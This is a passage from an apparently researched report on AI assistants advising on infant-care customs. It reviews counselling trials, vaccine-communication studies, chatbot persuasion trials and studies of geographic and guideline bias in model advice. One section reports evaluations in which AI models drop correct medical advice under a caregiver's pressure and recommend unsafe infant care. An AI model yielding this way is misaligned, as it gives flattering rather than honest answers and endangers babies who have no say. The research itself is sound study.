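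HIV also complicated the message. About 29% of pregnant women in South Africa had the virus, compared with 6% in the other countries. *Supervision of community peer counsellors for infant feeding in South Africa* explains that the health service gave free formula to mothers with HIV who chose not to breastfeed. The South African mothers in the analysis were HIV-negative, so this can't be the whole explanation, but they lived among people who had heard that formula was sometimes the right choice.

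The question families were asking may also have mattered. In Burkina Faso and Uganda, nearly everyone already breastfed, and counsellors had to convince mothers that breast milk alone was enough. The title of one Ugandan study, *If I have money, I cannot allow my baby to breastfeed only …*, suggests that some still found this hard to accept years later. But the three countries also differed in wealth, HIV, formula use and recruitment, so comparing them can't show which difference was decisive.

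A large British trial shows that frequent, sympathetic contact isn't always enough either. *Peer support intervention (ABA-feed) to improve breastfeeding* (Jolly, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 2,475 women expecting their first child. About half were offered a trained volunteer or paid helper who respected whatever feeding method they chose and, after the birth, kept in touch mainly by text and phone. The typical woman in this group had 19 contacts. At eight weeks, 69.8% of the supported group were doing any breastfeeding, compared with 68.8% of those with usual care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 3 points worse to 4 points better, which excludes the 7-point gain the researchers had considered worthwhile.

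The women in this group had less to change than those in Dhaka. About 80% already planned to give mainly or only breast milk, 70% had degrees, and all of them could see midwives and health visitors. At eight weeks the women with helpers did report more social support and slightly less anxiety, but neither difference lasted to 16 weeks. Parents could likewise find a chatbot kind and helpful without it changing what they do.

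Across the world, the average result is more favourable. Jolly and colleagues cite a 2022 Cochrane review that found moderate-certainty evidence that breastfeeding support probably makes mothers less likely to stop early. Professionals and lay helpers did about equally well, and four to eight contacts were possibly better than fewer or more. *Nutrition in Perinatal Midwifery Care*, a 2026 review, found the clearest benefits where counselling built mothers' confidence, used digital support or involved repeated contact. Another 2026 review, *Nutritional counseling strategies in breastfeeding*, covered 29 studies, but they varied widely in who gave the counselling, where and how.

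All of these programmes combined a manner of speaking with other things that may have helped. A counsellor in Dhaka was probably polite, but she also came back every two weeks, helped with sore nipples and knew the neighbourhood. None of these feeding trials gave two groups the same visits and information and varied only how the counsellors spoke, so they can't isolate the effect of respect.

### Working with grandmothers and fathers

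Counselling only the mother assumes that she decides. *Family influences on child nutritional outcomes in Nairobi's informal settlements* found that grandmothers were key advisers to younger mothers. *Grandmothers* (Concha and Jovchelovitch, 2021) found the same in a poor district on the edge of a Colombian city, where many households also depended on a grandmother's income.

A project in Senegal, described by Aubel and colleagues in 2004, treated grandmothers as teachers. Facilitators used songs, stories and group discussions that praised the grandmothers' role and invited them to consider combining new advice with the old. Compared with villages where only the younger women had nutrition education, there were greater improvements in the grandmothers' knowledge and advice, the younger women's diets in pregnancy and the way they fed their babies. The project did not assign villages at random,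 so the villages may have differed from the start. Still, it is good evidence that grandmothers will change their advice when asked to help.

*Family‐Centred Breastfeeding Interventions to Improve Exclusive Breastfeeding* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of programmes that included fathers, grandparents or other relatives. Taken together, the programmes multiplied the odds of exclusive breastfeeding at six months by 2.9 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.5). If 30 in 100 mothers would have been breastfeeding exclusively without such a programme, about 56 would be with one.

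The true effect is probably smaller, because the reviewers rated 14 of the 19 studies at high risk of bias. Twelve had serious problems with randomisation, such as assigning families alternately or by date of admission. Staff who can predict the next assignment can steer keen families into the programme. Most of the studies also involved fathers, and the only programme that focused on grandmothers was a small one in Sierra Leone, with 97 grandmothers enrolled and 50 in the comparison group. The case for including a grandmother therefore rests much more on her influence in the household than on trials.

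### Whether corrections backfire

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting a false political claim could make some people believe it more strongly. Many health workers came to fear this "backfire effect". If it were common, an assistant that told a grandmother she was wrong about giving a baby water might make her more certain.

Later experiments suggest this kind of backfiring is rare. Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 political topics with more than 10,000 people and found none that reliably backfired. Nyhan himself concluded in 2021 that corrections usually make people's beliefs more accurate, at least for a while. But these experiments mostly used American political claims that participants read on a screen, and no participant had to give up something their own mother had taught them.

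The vaccine-message trials are closer to the situation of a parent asking an assistant. Nyhan and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to a control text or one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine:

| Message | What happened |
|---|---|
| Evidence that MMR doesn't cause autism | Fewer parents believed in the link, but the parents most opposed to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate |
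| Facts about the diseases | No clear benefit |
| Photographs of sick children | More parents believed that vaccines cause autism |
| A mother's story of her baby's near-fatal measles | More parents believed in serious side effects |

None of the messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The first result is often quoted as a backfire, but the correction did reduce the false belief. Only the intention to vaccinate fell, and only in a subgroup. Because the trial tested four messages on several outcomes, one such result could also be due to chance. Nyhan and Reifler found a similar pattern for the flu vaccine in 2015, but Haglin (2017) did not find it in a replication.

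Frightening material seems riskier than a plain correction. A photograph of a baby on a ventilator might convince a parent not to give honey, but in this trial, pictures and a dramatic story raised unintended worries.

The fading of corrections over time is a bigger problem than backfire. Carey and colleagues (2022) gave people in the United States, Britain and Canada fact-checks about COVID-19. False beliefs fell straight away, but the improvement had largely disappeared weeks later. A mother whose relatives repeat the old advice every day would probably forget the correction even sooner. Repeated visits may matter partly for this reason, although the feeding trials did not test it directly.

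Even a lasting change in a parent's views may not change what the baby is given. *A World without Measles and Rubella* reports that, unless parents lack basic knowledge, facts about vaccines tend to improve what they know but make little or no difference to whether they intend to vaccinate. In *Determinants of Appropriate Child Health and Nutrition Practices among Women* (Mwangome, Prentice and colleagues, 2010), 63 mothers in rural Gambia discussed what shaped their choices, including inequality between men and women and whether a mother had people to support her. If a mother already knows that her baby doesn't need water but is at work when her mother-in-law offers it, explaining hyponatraemia to her again won't help.

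### Stating a plan or asking a question

The evidence so far mostly favours listening, but research on vaccine appointments complicates this. Some clinicians open with a presumptive statement, such as "Sara is due for 2 shots today," while others ask a participatory question, such as "How do you feel about vaccines today?"

Opel and colleagues filmed 111 conversations about vaccination between clinicians and parents in the United States for a study published in 2013. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *shared decision making associated with increased parental resistance to vaccinations*, 83% of parents resisted the recommendation after a participatory opening and 26% after a presumptive one. But clinicians chose how to begin, and they used the participatory opening with 41% of hesitant parents and 11% of the others.

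By a rough calculation, hesitancy as the researchers measured it can't explain the whole gap. Half of the parents were hesitant, and they made up about 79% of those who got a question and 40% of those who got a statement. If every hesitant parent had resisted and nobody else had, those would also have been the resistance rates, but the real gap was wider. Clinicians may also have known things the questionnaire missed, such as which families had refused at the last visit. And a parent who is asked for an opinion has more opportunity to voice a doubt, so some of the "resistance" may be doubts that other parents kept to themselves.

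Only random assignment can settle whether the way a clinician opens the conversation makes a difference, and one trial used it. A doctor gave one-hour training sessions at 20 clinics in North Carolina on introducing the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to families of 11- and 12-year-olds. *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training* explains that half of the sessions taught clinicians to announce the vaccine and half taught them to invite a discussion. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* reports that the share of children who started the vaccine rose by 5.4 percentage points more in clinics with announcement training than in untrained clinics (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7). The conversation training made no clear difference. The reviewers rated this evidence as very low certainty.

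In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake* (2025), Opel, Robinson and colleagues then tested a combined approach at 24 clinics in Washington and Colorado. Clinicians at 12 clinics learned to begin with a statement and switch to motivational interviewing if a parent objected, while the other 12 clinics carried on as usual. The researchers followed 937 children whose parents had negative attitudes to vaccines. By 19 months, 22.2% of the children at the trained clinics had received every vaccine on time, compared with 18.2% at the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.45, but the confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 3.04, so the result is also consistent with no effect.

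That result is compatible with anything from modest harm to a large benefit. Children at the same clinic resembled one another much more than the researchers had expected, so after the usual correction, the 937 children provided about as much information as 210 unrelated children. The plan had allowed for about 400. The trained clinics did better in Washington (odds ratio 2.47, 1.09 to 5.59) but not in Colorado. The researchers had not planned to analyse the states separately, so the Washington result is more a reason to run another trial than a finding to act on.

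Professional advice already goes further than this evidence. *Successful Interventions to Improve Pediatric Vaccine Uptake in Hesitant Cohorts*, a 2025 review of seven studies, notes that the American Academy of Pediatrics included both presumptive language and motivational interviewing in a 2024 report on improving vaccine uptake.

Some researchers object to presumptive openings even if they work. According to *Addressing vaccine hesitancy requires an ethically consistent health strategy*, Leask and colleagues responded to the 2013 study by arguing that it had misrepresented participatory decision-making and that pressing parents to acquiesce could damage trust and eventually reduce vaccination. *Exploration of Vaccination Attitudes Among Parents and Caregivers* reports that parents were less satisfied with visits that began presumptively. Dissatisfied parents can leave a chatbot more easily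 than a doctor, whom they will usually have to see again.

A more basic reason not to apply the vaccine findings directly to customs is that a parent's agreement in the moment matters much less with customs. A nurse can give an injection minutes after announcing it, before the parent has had time to reconsider or consult anyone, but a family has to follow advice about water or honey at home, day after day, possibly against a grandmother's wishes. A presumptive statement would also be misleading where authorities disagree, as they do about solid food at 20 weeks.

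The useful part of the presumptive approach is probably its clarity. An assistant can say plainly that a newborn shouldn't have honey, then ask what the family hoped the honey would do. Opening with a vague question about the parent's feelings could suggest that giving honey is a matter of preference.

### Which parts have support

The table sorts the components by the evidence that each one changes what families do. "Indirect" means the evidence concerns another kind of decision, comes from comparisons without random assignment, or shows only a change in belief.

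| Component | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated personal counselling, starting in pregnancy | Trials | Large gains in Dhaka, Haryana, Burkina Faso and Uganda; little or none in South Africa and Britain |
| Including fathers or other relatives | Trials, mostly weak | Xie and colleagues found a large average effect, but most studies had a high risk of bias |
| Motivational interviewing | Indirect | Less vaccine hesitancy in a French trial; no clear gain when Opel and colleagues combined it with presumptive openings |
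| Stating the recommendation directly | Indirect | One HPV vaccine trial, with very low certainty |
| Correcting a false belief | Indirect | Beliefs improve, but often briefly and without a change in intention |
| Enlisting grandmothers | Indirect | The Senegalese project, which was not randomised |
| Choosing counsellors the community accepts | Indirect | Differences between the PROMISE-EBF countries |
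| Asking for the family's own explanation | None | Case histories and reasoning |
| The LEARN sequence | None | Teaching experience |
| A respectful tone by itself | None | No trial described above varied only the tone |

Repeated personal contact is the component with the best support, but a single chatbot reply can't provide it. No outcome trials support asking a family to explain its custom, but an assistant often needs the explanation anyway, for example to suggest a suitable substitute. Respect is justified without trial evidence, but an assistant's developer shouldn't assume that a politer answer will stop more families from giving babies honey.

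## How people react when a chatbot contradicts local practice

A chatbot can't visit a mother fifteen times or live in her neighbourhood, so its developers mostly have to rely on wording. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) tested a context-aware note, which is a sentence that names the treatment people expect locally and explains why the advice differs.

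The participants were 200 adults questioned in July 2024 at a large workplace campus in Bangalore, India, whose staff include researchers and engineers as well as cleaners, drivers and cooks. About half had a degree, and the rest had left education by the end of school. About a third were parents.

### Three patients and three versions of the advice

The researchers and two local doctors wrote cases about illnesses that Indian doctors often treat differently from what the guidelines recommend. They cite one study in which 18% to 62% of children with diarrhoea received unsuitable antibiotics or drugs that slow the gut, and another in which 61% of outpatients got an injection although only 5% to 10% needed one.

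| Patient | Guideline advice | Locally expected treatment | Context-aware note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Rest, fluids and steam; paracetamol if the fever passes 100°F | Rest, fluids and steam; antibiotics for five days | This treatment is preferable to antibiotics, which treat bacterial infections rather than colds |
| Toddler of 18 months with six to eight watery stools in a day and no fever | Oral rehydration solution, and zinc for two weeks | Oral rehydration solution, and an antidiarrhoeal drug three times a day | Antidiarrhoeal drugs can work quickly, but children under two shouldn't have them |
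| Woman of 20 with tension headaches for three months | Food, sleep, and painkillers by mouth for severe pain | Food, sleep, and a paracetamol injection that day | An injection is possible, but only advisable in acute cases |

Participants read screenshots of scripted WhatsApp conversations with a chatbot, or heard a researcher read them aloud, but did not talk to a chatbot themselves. In every version the chatbot asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis, so the conversations differed mainly in the treatment advice at the end.

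One group of 100 people chose between the locally expected treatment and plain guideline advice. For another 100, the guideline advice included the note. For each illness, the researchers asked, "Which bot's advice would you accept?" They counted each participant as preferring the kind of advice he or she chose at least twice.

### What people chose, and why

| | Guideline advice was plain | Guideline advice had the note |
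|---|---|---|
| Preferred the guideline advice | 46% | 85% |
| Preferred the local treatment | 54% | 15% |
| Chose the guideline advice all three times | 11% | 43% |
| Chose the local treatment all three times | 23% | 2% |

In the study by Raghunath and colleagues, 54 out of 100 people rejected plain guideline advice. That is compatible with an even split, and the researchers report in their results that the majority was not statistically significant, so their abstract's claim that a majority of users reject such advice is too strong. Responses differed much more clearly by education, with plain guideline advice persuading 64% of the participants with degrees but only 28% of the others. Gender, being a parent and recent experience of the illness made no significant difference.

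With the note, guideline advice did better in both groups, but an education gap remained. The paper doesn't give percentages for this gap, but its reported effect size would mean that nearly everyone with a degree preferred the advice with the note, compared with roughly seven in ten of those without one.

Many people who rejected the plain advice felt that it offered no treatment. One said that patients can rest by themselves and asked why anyone would take time off work to be told so. Another suspected a scam because the chatbot began by saying that no medicine was needed. Some participants considered a child's illness an emergency and wanted to give the toddler anything that would work fast.

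Other participants trusted what had seemed to work before, such as the antibiotics their own doctor always gave for a fever. Only two of the first 100 participants chose the plain advice because antibiotics don't treat viruses. Participants also described the chatbot that prescribed more as smarter, more empathetic and more like a doctor, although the conversations were otherwise equivalent. One participant knew that zinc treats diarrhoea but chose the other chatbot because it seemed smarter.

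In the second group, many people liked having a reason they could think about or check elsewhere. Some didn't examine the reason but took its presence as a sign that the chatbot was well educated. The note put a few people off. One said that Indian doctors have no time to discuss alternatives, and another wondered why a machine that was right would need to explain itself. A third pointed out that the note ignored the work pressures of the man with the cold.

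### What the Bangalore study can't settle

No participant in this study compared the plain advice with the annotated advice. The apparent effect of the note comes from comparing two groups that the researchers recruited separately. Still, the groups were similar in age, sex and education, and the gap between 46% and 85% is too large to put down to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 27 to 51 points). Something about the annotated version very probably made people more willing to accept it.

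It is hard to tell which part of the note made the difference, because it acknowledged local practice, gave a reason and made the reply longer all at once. It also undermined the competing advice. A participant could read that children under two shouldn't have antidiarrhoeal drugs and then see the other chatbot prescribe one for an 18-month-old. Participants may have just learned a relevant fact, in which case the reason alone would have worked as well. A third version that gave the reason without mentioning local practice would have tested this.

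A researcher also sat with each participant, and some participants may have guessed which answer she hoped to hear. All the participants were choosing for an imaginary patient. A father who accepts rehydration solution and zinc on a screen may still buy the antidiarrhoeal drug when his own daughter is ill and the pharmacist recommends it. The study's age matters less than it would in a test of a particular model, because the researchers wrote the advice themselves. But many more people have used chatbots since July 2024, and people may now judge chatbots differently.

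The biggest difference from infant care is that these local norms came from doctors' prescribing. Someone who expects antibiotics wants to get well, and the note offers another way to do that. A family that gives a newborn honey in tahnik wants an elder's blessing, which an explanation of bacterial spores doesn't provide. Gripe water is closer to the antibiotics case, since some doctors prescribe it and parents mostly want the crying to stop. A context-aware note is worth using because it is easy to add and unlikely to do harm if it is accurate, but the 85% is not a forecast of how many families would give up a custom.

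### Chatbots that try to change parents' minds

Randomised trials with live chatbots avoid some of these problems, although the recent ones with parents mostly concern vaccines. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children, as far as they knew, had not had the HPV vaccine. Some spent at least three minutes reading their government's vaccine information, and others spent at least as long with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version wrote in its usual style and the other in short, conversational messages.

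*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger American trial from October 2025, whose 7,368 participants had unvaccinated children or no children yet. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes a trial with 180 American parents who were hesitant about the MMR vaccine. They read a short briefing, and then a chatbot gave them a motivational interview, the counselling method that midwives used in the French trial.

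A trial in China measured what parents did as well as what they intended. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, randomised 180 school classes and followed 2,671 parents of girls aged about 12 to 15. Parents in half of the classes could use a chatbot that drew on verified information from Chinese health authorities.

| Trial | Compared with | First result | Later result |
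|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | No message; official information | Intention rose by 0.48 standard deviations (usual style) and 0.33 (conversational); official information, 0.53 | At 45 days, no chatbot effect; a modest effect from official information |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | An unrelated chat; an official brochure | Intention rose by 9.7 points out of 100 for sons and 7.7 for daughters; brochure, 8.0 and 5.5 | None reported |
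| *Informational briefing* | A briefing and chat about car seats | Intention rose by 1.0 on a seven-point scale | A similar effect in a separate sample of 66 |
| Hou and colleagues | Usual care | After two weeks, 7.1% had vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% | None reported |

These chatbots clearly changed what parents said they would do, at least for a while. But two trials compared a chatbot with official written information, and the chatbot did not do significantly better than the text in either one. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the senior researcher on the three-country trial, says in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026) that "comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test". The MMR trial had no group that read the vaccine briefing without the interview, so it can't show how much the conversation added.

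A friendlier manner didn't obviously help either. In the three-country trial, the conversational chatbot had the smallest effect of the three materials, though its confidence interval overlapped with that of the usual style. It also wrote only about 370 words per parent, compared with 820, so parents may have been responding to the amount of information. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups than out of the group that got no message, which makes the results somewhat less certain. None of the three materials increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child.

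The Chinese result is consistent with this, though it looks different. Parents in the chatbot group became no more willing to vaccinate or confident in the vaccine than the others. About three-quarters had been willing at the start, and the chatbot seems to have helped some of them act. In the chatbot group, 49% of parents consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. Most of the difference in the main result came from self-reported appointments. After two weeks, only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine, compared with one in the other group. The researchers also sent reminders every four days to the chatbot group alone, which could explain some of the effect.

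For infant care, this suggests that an assistant may help most when a mother already wants to follow the guidance and needs a next step, such as whom to call or what to tell a relative. But the effect faded in the three-country trial, so a single conversation about water may not be enough, because a family has to follow the advice for months.

### When the caregiver objects

Correct advice is not much use if the assistant withdraws it as soon as a mother replies that her family has always given babies honey. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for an assistant's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested for it with 450 cases, based on clinical guidance, in which the user was looking after a child, an older adult or an animal. A second AI model played the caregiver and kept asking for worse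 care for up to five turns. The table shows how often models gave inappropriate advice after first answering a case appropriately.

| Model | Caregiver had no stated preference | Caregiver wanted worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 34% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 70% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% | 75% |

Most of these failures came after the first reply. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of cases at first, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth turn. When the simulated caregiver asked for the right treatment instead, failure rates stayed close to those in the neutral conversations, so the models were responding to what the caregiver wanted and not just to the length of the conversation.

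In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 offered acid-suppressing medicine for a baby's ordinary spit-up while listing the medical objections to it. In another, where the parent hadn't asked for worse care, Kimi K2.5 recommended tilting a baby's mattress, which can obstruct breathing. Both GPT-5.6 models did worst on questions about nutrition and hydration, the category closest to most of the customs discussed here. Caregivers who stressed that they couldn't manage the proper care got inappropriate advice most often. An exhausted mother who says she can't keep getting up to the cot would be making this appeal.

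The figures in the table are probably too high, because an AI model graded the conversations more harshly than people did. On a matched set of conversations, a preference for worse care raised the failure rate by 47 percentage points by the model's grading, and by 20 and 17 points by the grading of two medical trainees, which is still enough to matter.

Other studies give very different rates. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, challenged five openly available models once after each had answered a medical question correctly. The models switched to the user's false claim in 7.0% of trials overall, and in 5.1% when the user was a layperson. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* found an overall rate of 7.1% in five commercial models, and the rates for individual models ranged from 2.4% to 15.3%.

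Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models over five turns of increasing pressure to agree with an unsafe belief. The models agreed in 5.9% of first replies and in 58.5% of replies after the user cited personal experience. The rate fell to 39.0% when the user mentioned friends and family, though many of those replies were merely vague, and rose to 75.7% when the user finally demanded agreement. Because the pressure always came in the same order, the study can't show whether a grandmother's experience is more persuasive than a neighbour's. Most of the models were also small or fairly old. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 22% of replies.

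Much of this range probably reflects how long the user persists, along with the choice of models and how strictly the judge scored them. A mother who objects once and then drops the subject is closer to the situation behind the 5% figure. Records of real conversations suggest that persistent pressure is unusual. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% on average in other areas. According to the company's automatic grader, sycophancy, which included excessive praise as well as abandoned advice, occurred in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Infant care was among the high-stakes subjects people asked about, but the company doesn't give a separate rate for it.

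A user doesn't need a good argument to change an assistant's answer. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis, and nine models adopted it in 23% of conversations. Patients who only expressed doubt, without suggesting another diagnosis, changed the models' leading diagnosis more often than most of those who argued for one. Similarly, Ping and colleagues found that once a model had answered, users who just contradicted it swayed it more often (8.7%) than users who cited several fake sources (5.7%). A relative's "I don't think that's right" may therefore be harder for an assistant to handle than a link to a bad website.

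Models also don't become more careful when the user is not the patient. In matched cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues found that a request for worse care raised failures by about 35 points when it came from the patient and 33 when it came from the patient's adult child. A competent adult may choose a worse treatment for herself, but a parent who gives a baby honey is choosing for someone who has no say.

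### What reduces it

Telling a model to resist pressure helps only partly. In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues instructed models to put appropriate care for the patient first while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes. Failures fell from 40% to 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 57% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5. In Joy and Farhan's test, an explicit warning against sycophancy cut unsafe agreement from 58% to 44% of replies. Giving a model the right answer isn't enough either. When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer in the background instructions, the model still gave way to 6.3% of challenges, compared with 7.8% without it. A developer who only loads national guidelines into an infant-care chatbot would still have most of this problem.

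Training may do more to reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained newer models on invented conversations based on the ways people push back, and one of them was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor when giving relationship advice. The two models also differed in other ways, so the company doesn't claim the training caused the drop.

The wording of the reply may matter too. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models up to four times on difficult diagnoses. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its original diagnosis in 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 5%. Both Gemini and Claude models used polite phrases such as "You raise a valid point". The researchers noticed that Gemini models tended to follow these with "but" and restate their answer, while Claude models tended to follow them with "and" and move towards the user's view. They saw this pattern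 when reading the replies and did not test it in an experiment. It is consistent with the context-aware note, which also acknowledges what people expect and then keeps to the advice. Nobody in Bangalore could reply to the note, so its effect on a caregiver who then objects is unknown.

An assistant that never changed its answer would also be a poor adviser. If a mother objects that her baby is nine months old, not two months, the advice about water should change. These studies deliberately avoided such cases. Manoranjan and colleagues had their patients add no new symptoms, and Joy and Farhan used only topics with a clear medical consensus. Their findings therefore apply much better to honey for a newborn than to solid food at 20 weeks, when a paediatric society may support a parent who prefers to start.

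## Whose guidance assistants give

An assistant can keep to its advice when a caregiver objects and still be wrong, because it is following another country's guidance. A parent who asks about gripe water may not mention where she lives. Researchers have found signs that assistants may then guess the country from the language of the question or default to American guidelines.

### Guessing the country from the language

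Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on one imaginary patient, a 38-year-old with blurred vision, morning nausea, occasional spots before the eyes and a two-week headache that painkillers didn't relieve. These symptoms can come from a tension headache or from dangerous pressure inside the skull. Wong wrote the description in six languages and submitted each version 30 times, asking the model to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and recommend an emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an extra sentence that placed the patient in the United States.

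| Language | Average severity | Sent to an emergency room, no location given | Sent to an emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the illness as about equally serious in every language, but it never sent the patient described in Hindi or Japanese to an emergency room unless Wong mentioned the United States. Naming a foreign city in the English version lowered the rate of emergency-room referrals from 30% to 7% for Tokyo and to 0% for Mumbai. When Wong had the model translate the Japanese description into English before assessing it, the rate rose from 0% to 37%, so it is unlikely that the Japanese version simply described a milder illness.

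According to Wong, the model infers the country from the language and bases its recommendation on how people there usually seek care. People in Japan usually go to a clinic first, for example, while American doctors tend to be cautious and send patients to hospital. The model's written reasoning never mentioned a location, so a patient reading it could not have noticed the assumption.

The location results support much of this explanation, but not all of it. Even when every patient was in the United States, the rates ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese. They should have converged if language mattered only as a clue to the country. Perhaps the model treated a Chinese speaker in America as a visitor with no regular doctor, but Wong didn't test that. The Arabic result is also hard to explain this way, because people speak Arabic in more than twenty countries with very different health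 systems, yet its rate without a location matched the English one.

The experiment covered one model and one adult patient, and Wong notes that results might differ for children's illnesses. Neither doctors nor independent native speakers checked that the six descriptions were equivalent. No doctors assessed the patient for comparison, so the study shows that the advice differed but not which advice was best. With 30 runs per language, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

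### A Hindi-speaking parent in London

No one has repeated this experiment with infant-care questions, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a mother in London asks in Hindi when her baby can start solid food. If the assistant assumes she lives in India, the age it gives will probably still be right, because both countries advise waiting until about six months. But it might send her to an Indian clinic or helpline and never mention her health visitor, who could see the baby for free.

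Gripe water is a riskier question because the Indian and British versions of Woodward's have different minimum ages. If the baby is three weeks old, an assistant that assumes an Indian setting could approve something that the British label rules out. But the family may well have an Indian bottle if a grandmother brought it over. The assistant would then need both the Indian ingredients and the British age limit, and assuming a single country would give it only one of them.

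Conversely, a father in Delhi who types in English may get advice written for American or British homes. Kleinman and Benson warn against inferring a patient's beliefs from ethnicity, and language is an equally poor guide to where someone lives. Wong recommends telling the model the patient's country, or having it ask when the country is unknown. The large effect of one added sentence suggests that knowing the country would change the answers, whatever the exact mechanism.

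### American guidelines as the default

A test by French radiologists found a different pattern. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which an American medical society recommends one scan or timing and a French, British, Canadian or pan-European society recommends another. In suspected stroke, for instance, American protocols favour a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favour early MRI.

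The researchers first asked the models which scan to order, in English and then in French, without naming a guideline. Next they told each model which guideline to follow. Finally they tried two remedies, letting the model search the web and attaching the full guideline. They ran the main tests in spring 2025 on models from three continents. Every figure in the table is out of 30.

| | DeepSeek R1 (China) | GPT-o3 (US) | Mistral Large (France) |
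|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, question in English: followed the American one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, question in French: followed the American one | 25 | 26 | 24 |
| Told to follow a named American guideline: did so correctly | 26 | 23 | 24 |
| Told to follow a named non-American guideline: did so correctly | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| The same, with web search | 15 | 24 | 19 |
| The same, with the guideline attached | 26 | 27 | 24 |

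The models may not have been wrong in the first row, because a doctor who asks in English and gives no location could be American. The answers to the French questions are harder to excuse, since few French-speaking doctors work under American guidelines. The clearest failures are in the fourth row, where the models were explicitly told to follow a particular guideline and got it right only about a third of the time. Bazerbachi and colleagues blame the training data, in which American medical writing predominates. That would explain why the French and Chinese models did no better than the American one.

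Attaching the guideline helped most. According to the paper's abstract, every model scored above 90% with this method, but in the results Mistral Large scored 87% across American and other guidelines combined. Web search was less reliable, and DeepSeek R1 still got half of the non-American cases wrong when using it. More recent models may do better, though the researchers found the same bias in MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. When told to follow non-American guidelines in English, it did so in one case out of 30.

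Language made a large difference in Wong's experiment and very little here, plausibly because the questions differed in kind. Wong's experiment asked whether to go to a hospital or a clinic, which depends on everyday habits that people describe online in their own language. The questions here were about which scan to order, and the answers come from specialist documents, mostly in English. If so, an assistant might make both errors at once, sending a Hindi speaker to the sort of clinic she would use in India while quoting an American medical society on what to feed the baby. However, the studies used different models a year apart, which could instead explain the difference.

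In infant care, defaulting to American guidance would do little harm where authorities agree, as they do about honey. It would matter most for bed-sharing. A mother in Leeds with none of the known risk factors for bed-sharing would get the American advice never to share a bed with her baby, and might miss the NHS's advice on making it safer. The default would also affect the answer about giving water to a formula-fed baby in a heatwave.

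### What the answer keys leave out

Researchers have evaluated assistants on breastfeeding and pregnancy several times, mostly with encouraging results. Each evaluation scores responses against an answer key, and the choice of key determines which errors the evaluation can detect. No published study seems to have tested whose answer assistants give to an infant-care question on which national authorities disagree.

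In *Benchmarking AI Chatbots for Maternal Lactation Support*, Aslan and Aslan (2025) put 20 common questions about milk supply to ChatGPT-4o Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Copilot Pro, and checked the facts in the answers against guidance from WHO, NICE, CDC and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists. ChatGPT came first, with 95% of its content in line with the guidelines, and Copilot more often left things out or oversimplified. With so few questions, each one accounts for five percentage points.

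Pooling guidance from four authorities works well when they agree, and they probably agree on most questions about milk supply. On bed-sharing, an answer key combining American and British advice would contain two answers. The scorers would have to accept both or choose one, and readers couldn't tell from a high score which they had done. The actual key also included no Turkish guidance, although both researchers work in Istanbul, so an assistant could get full marks and still give a mother there advice that her own clinic would contradict.

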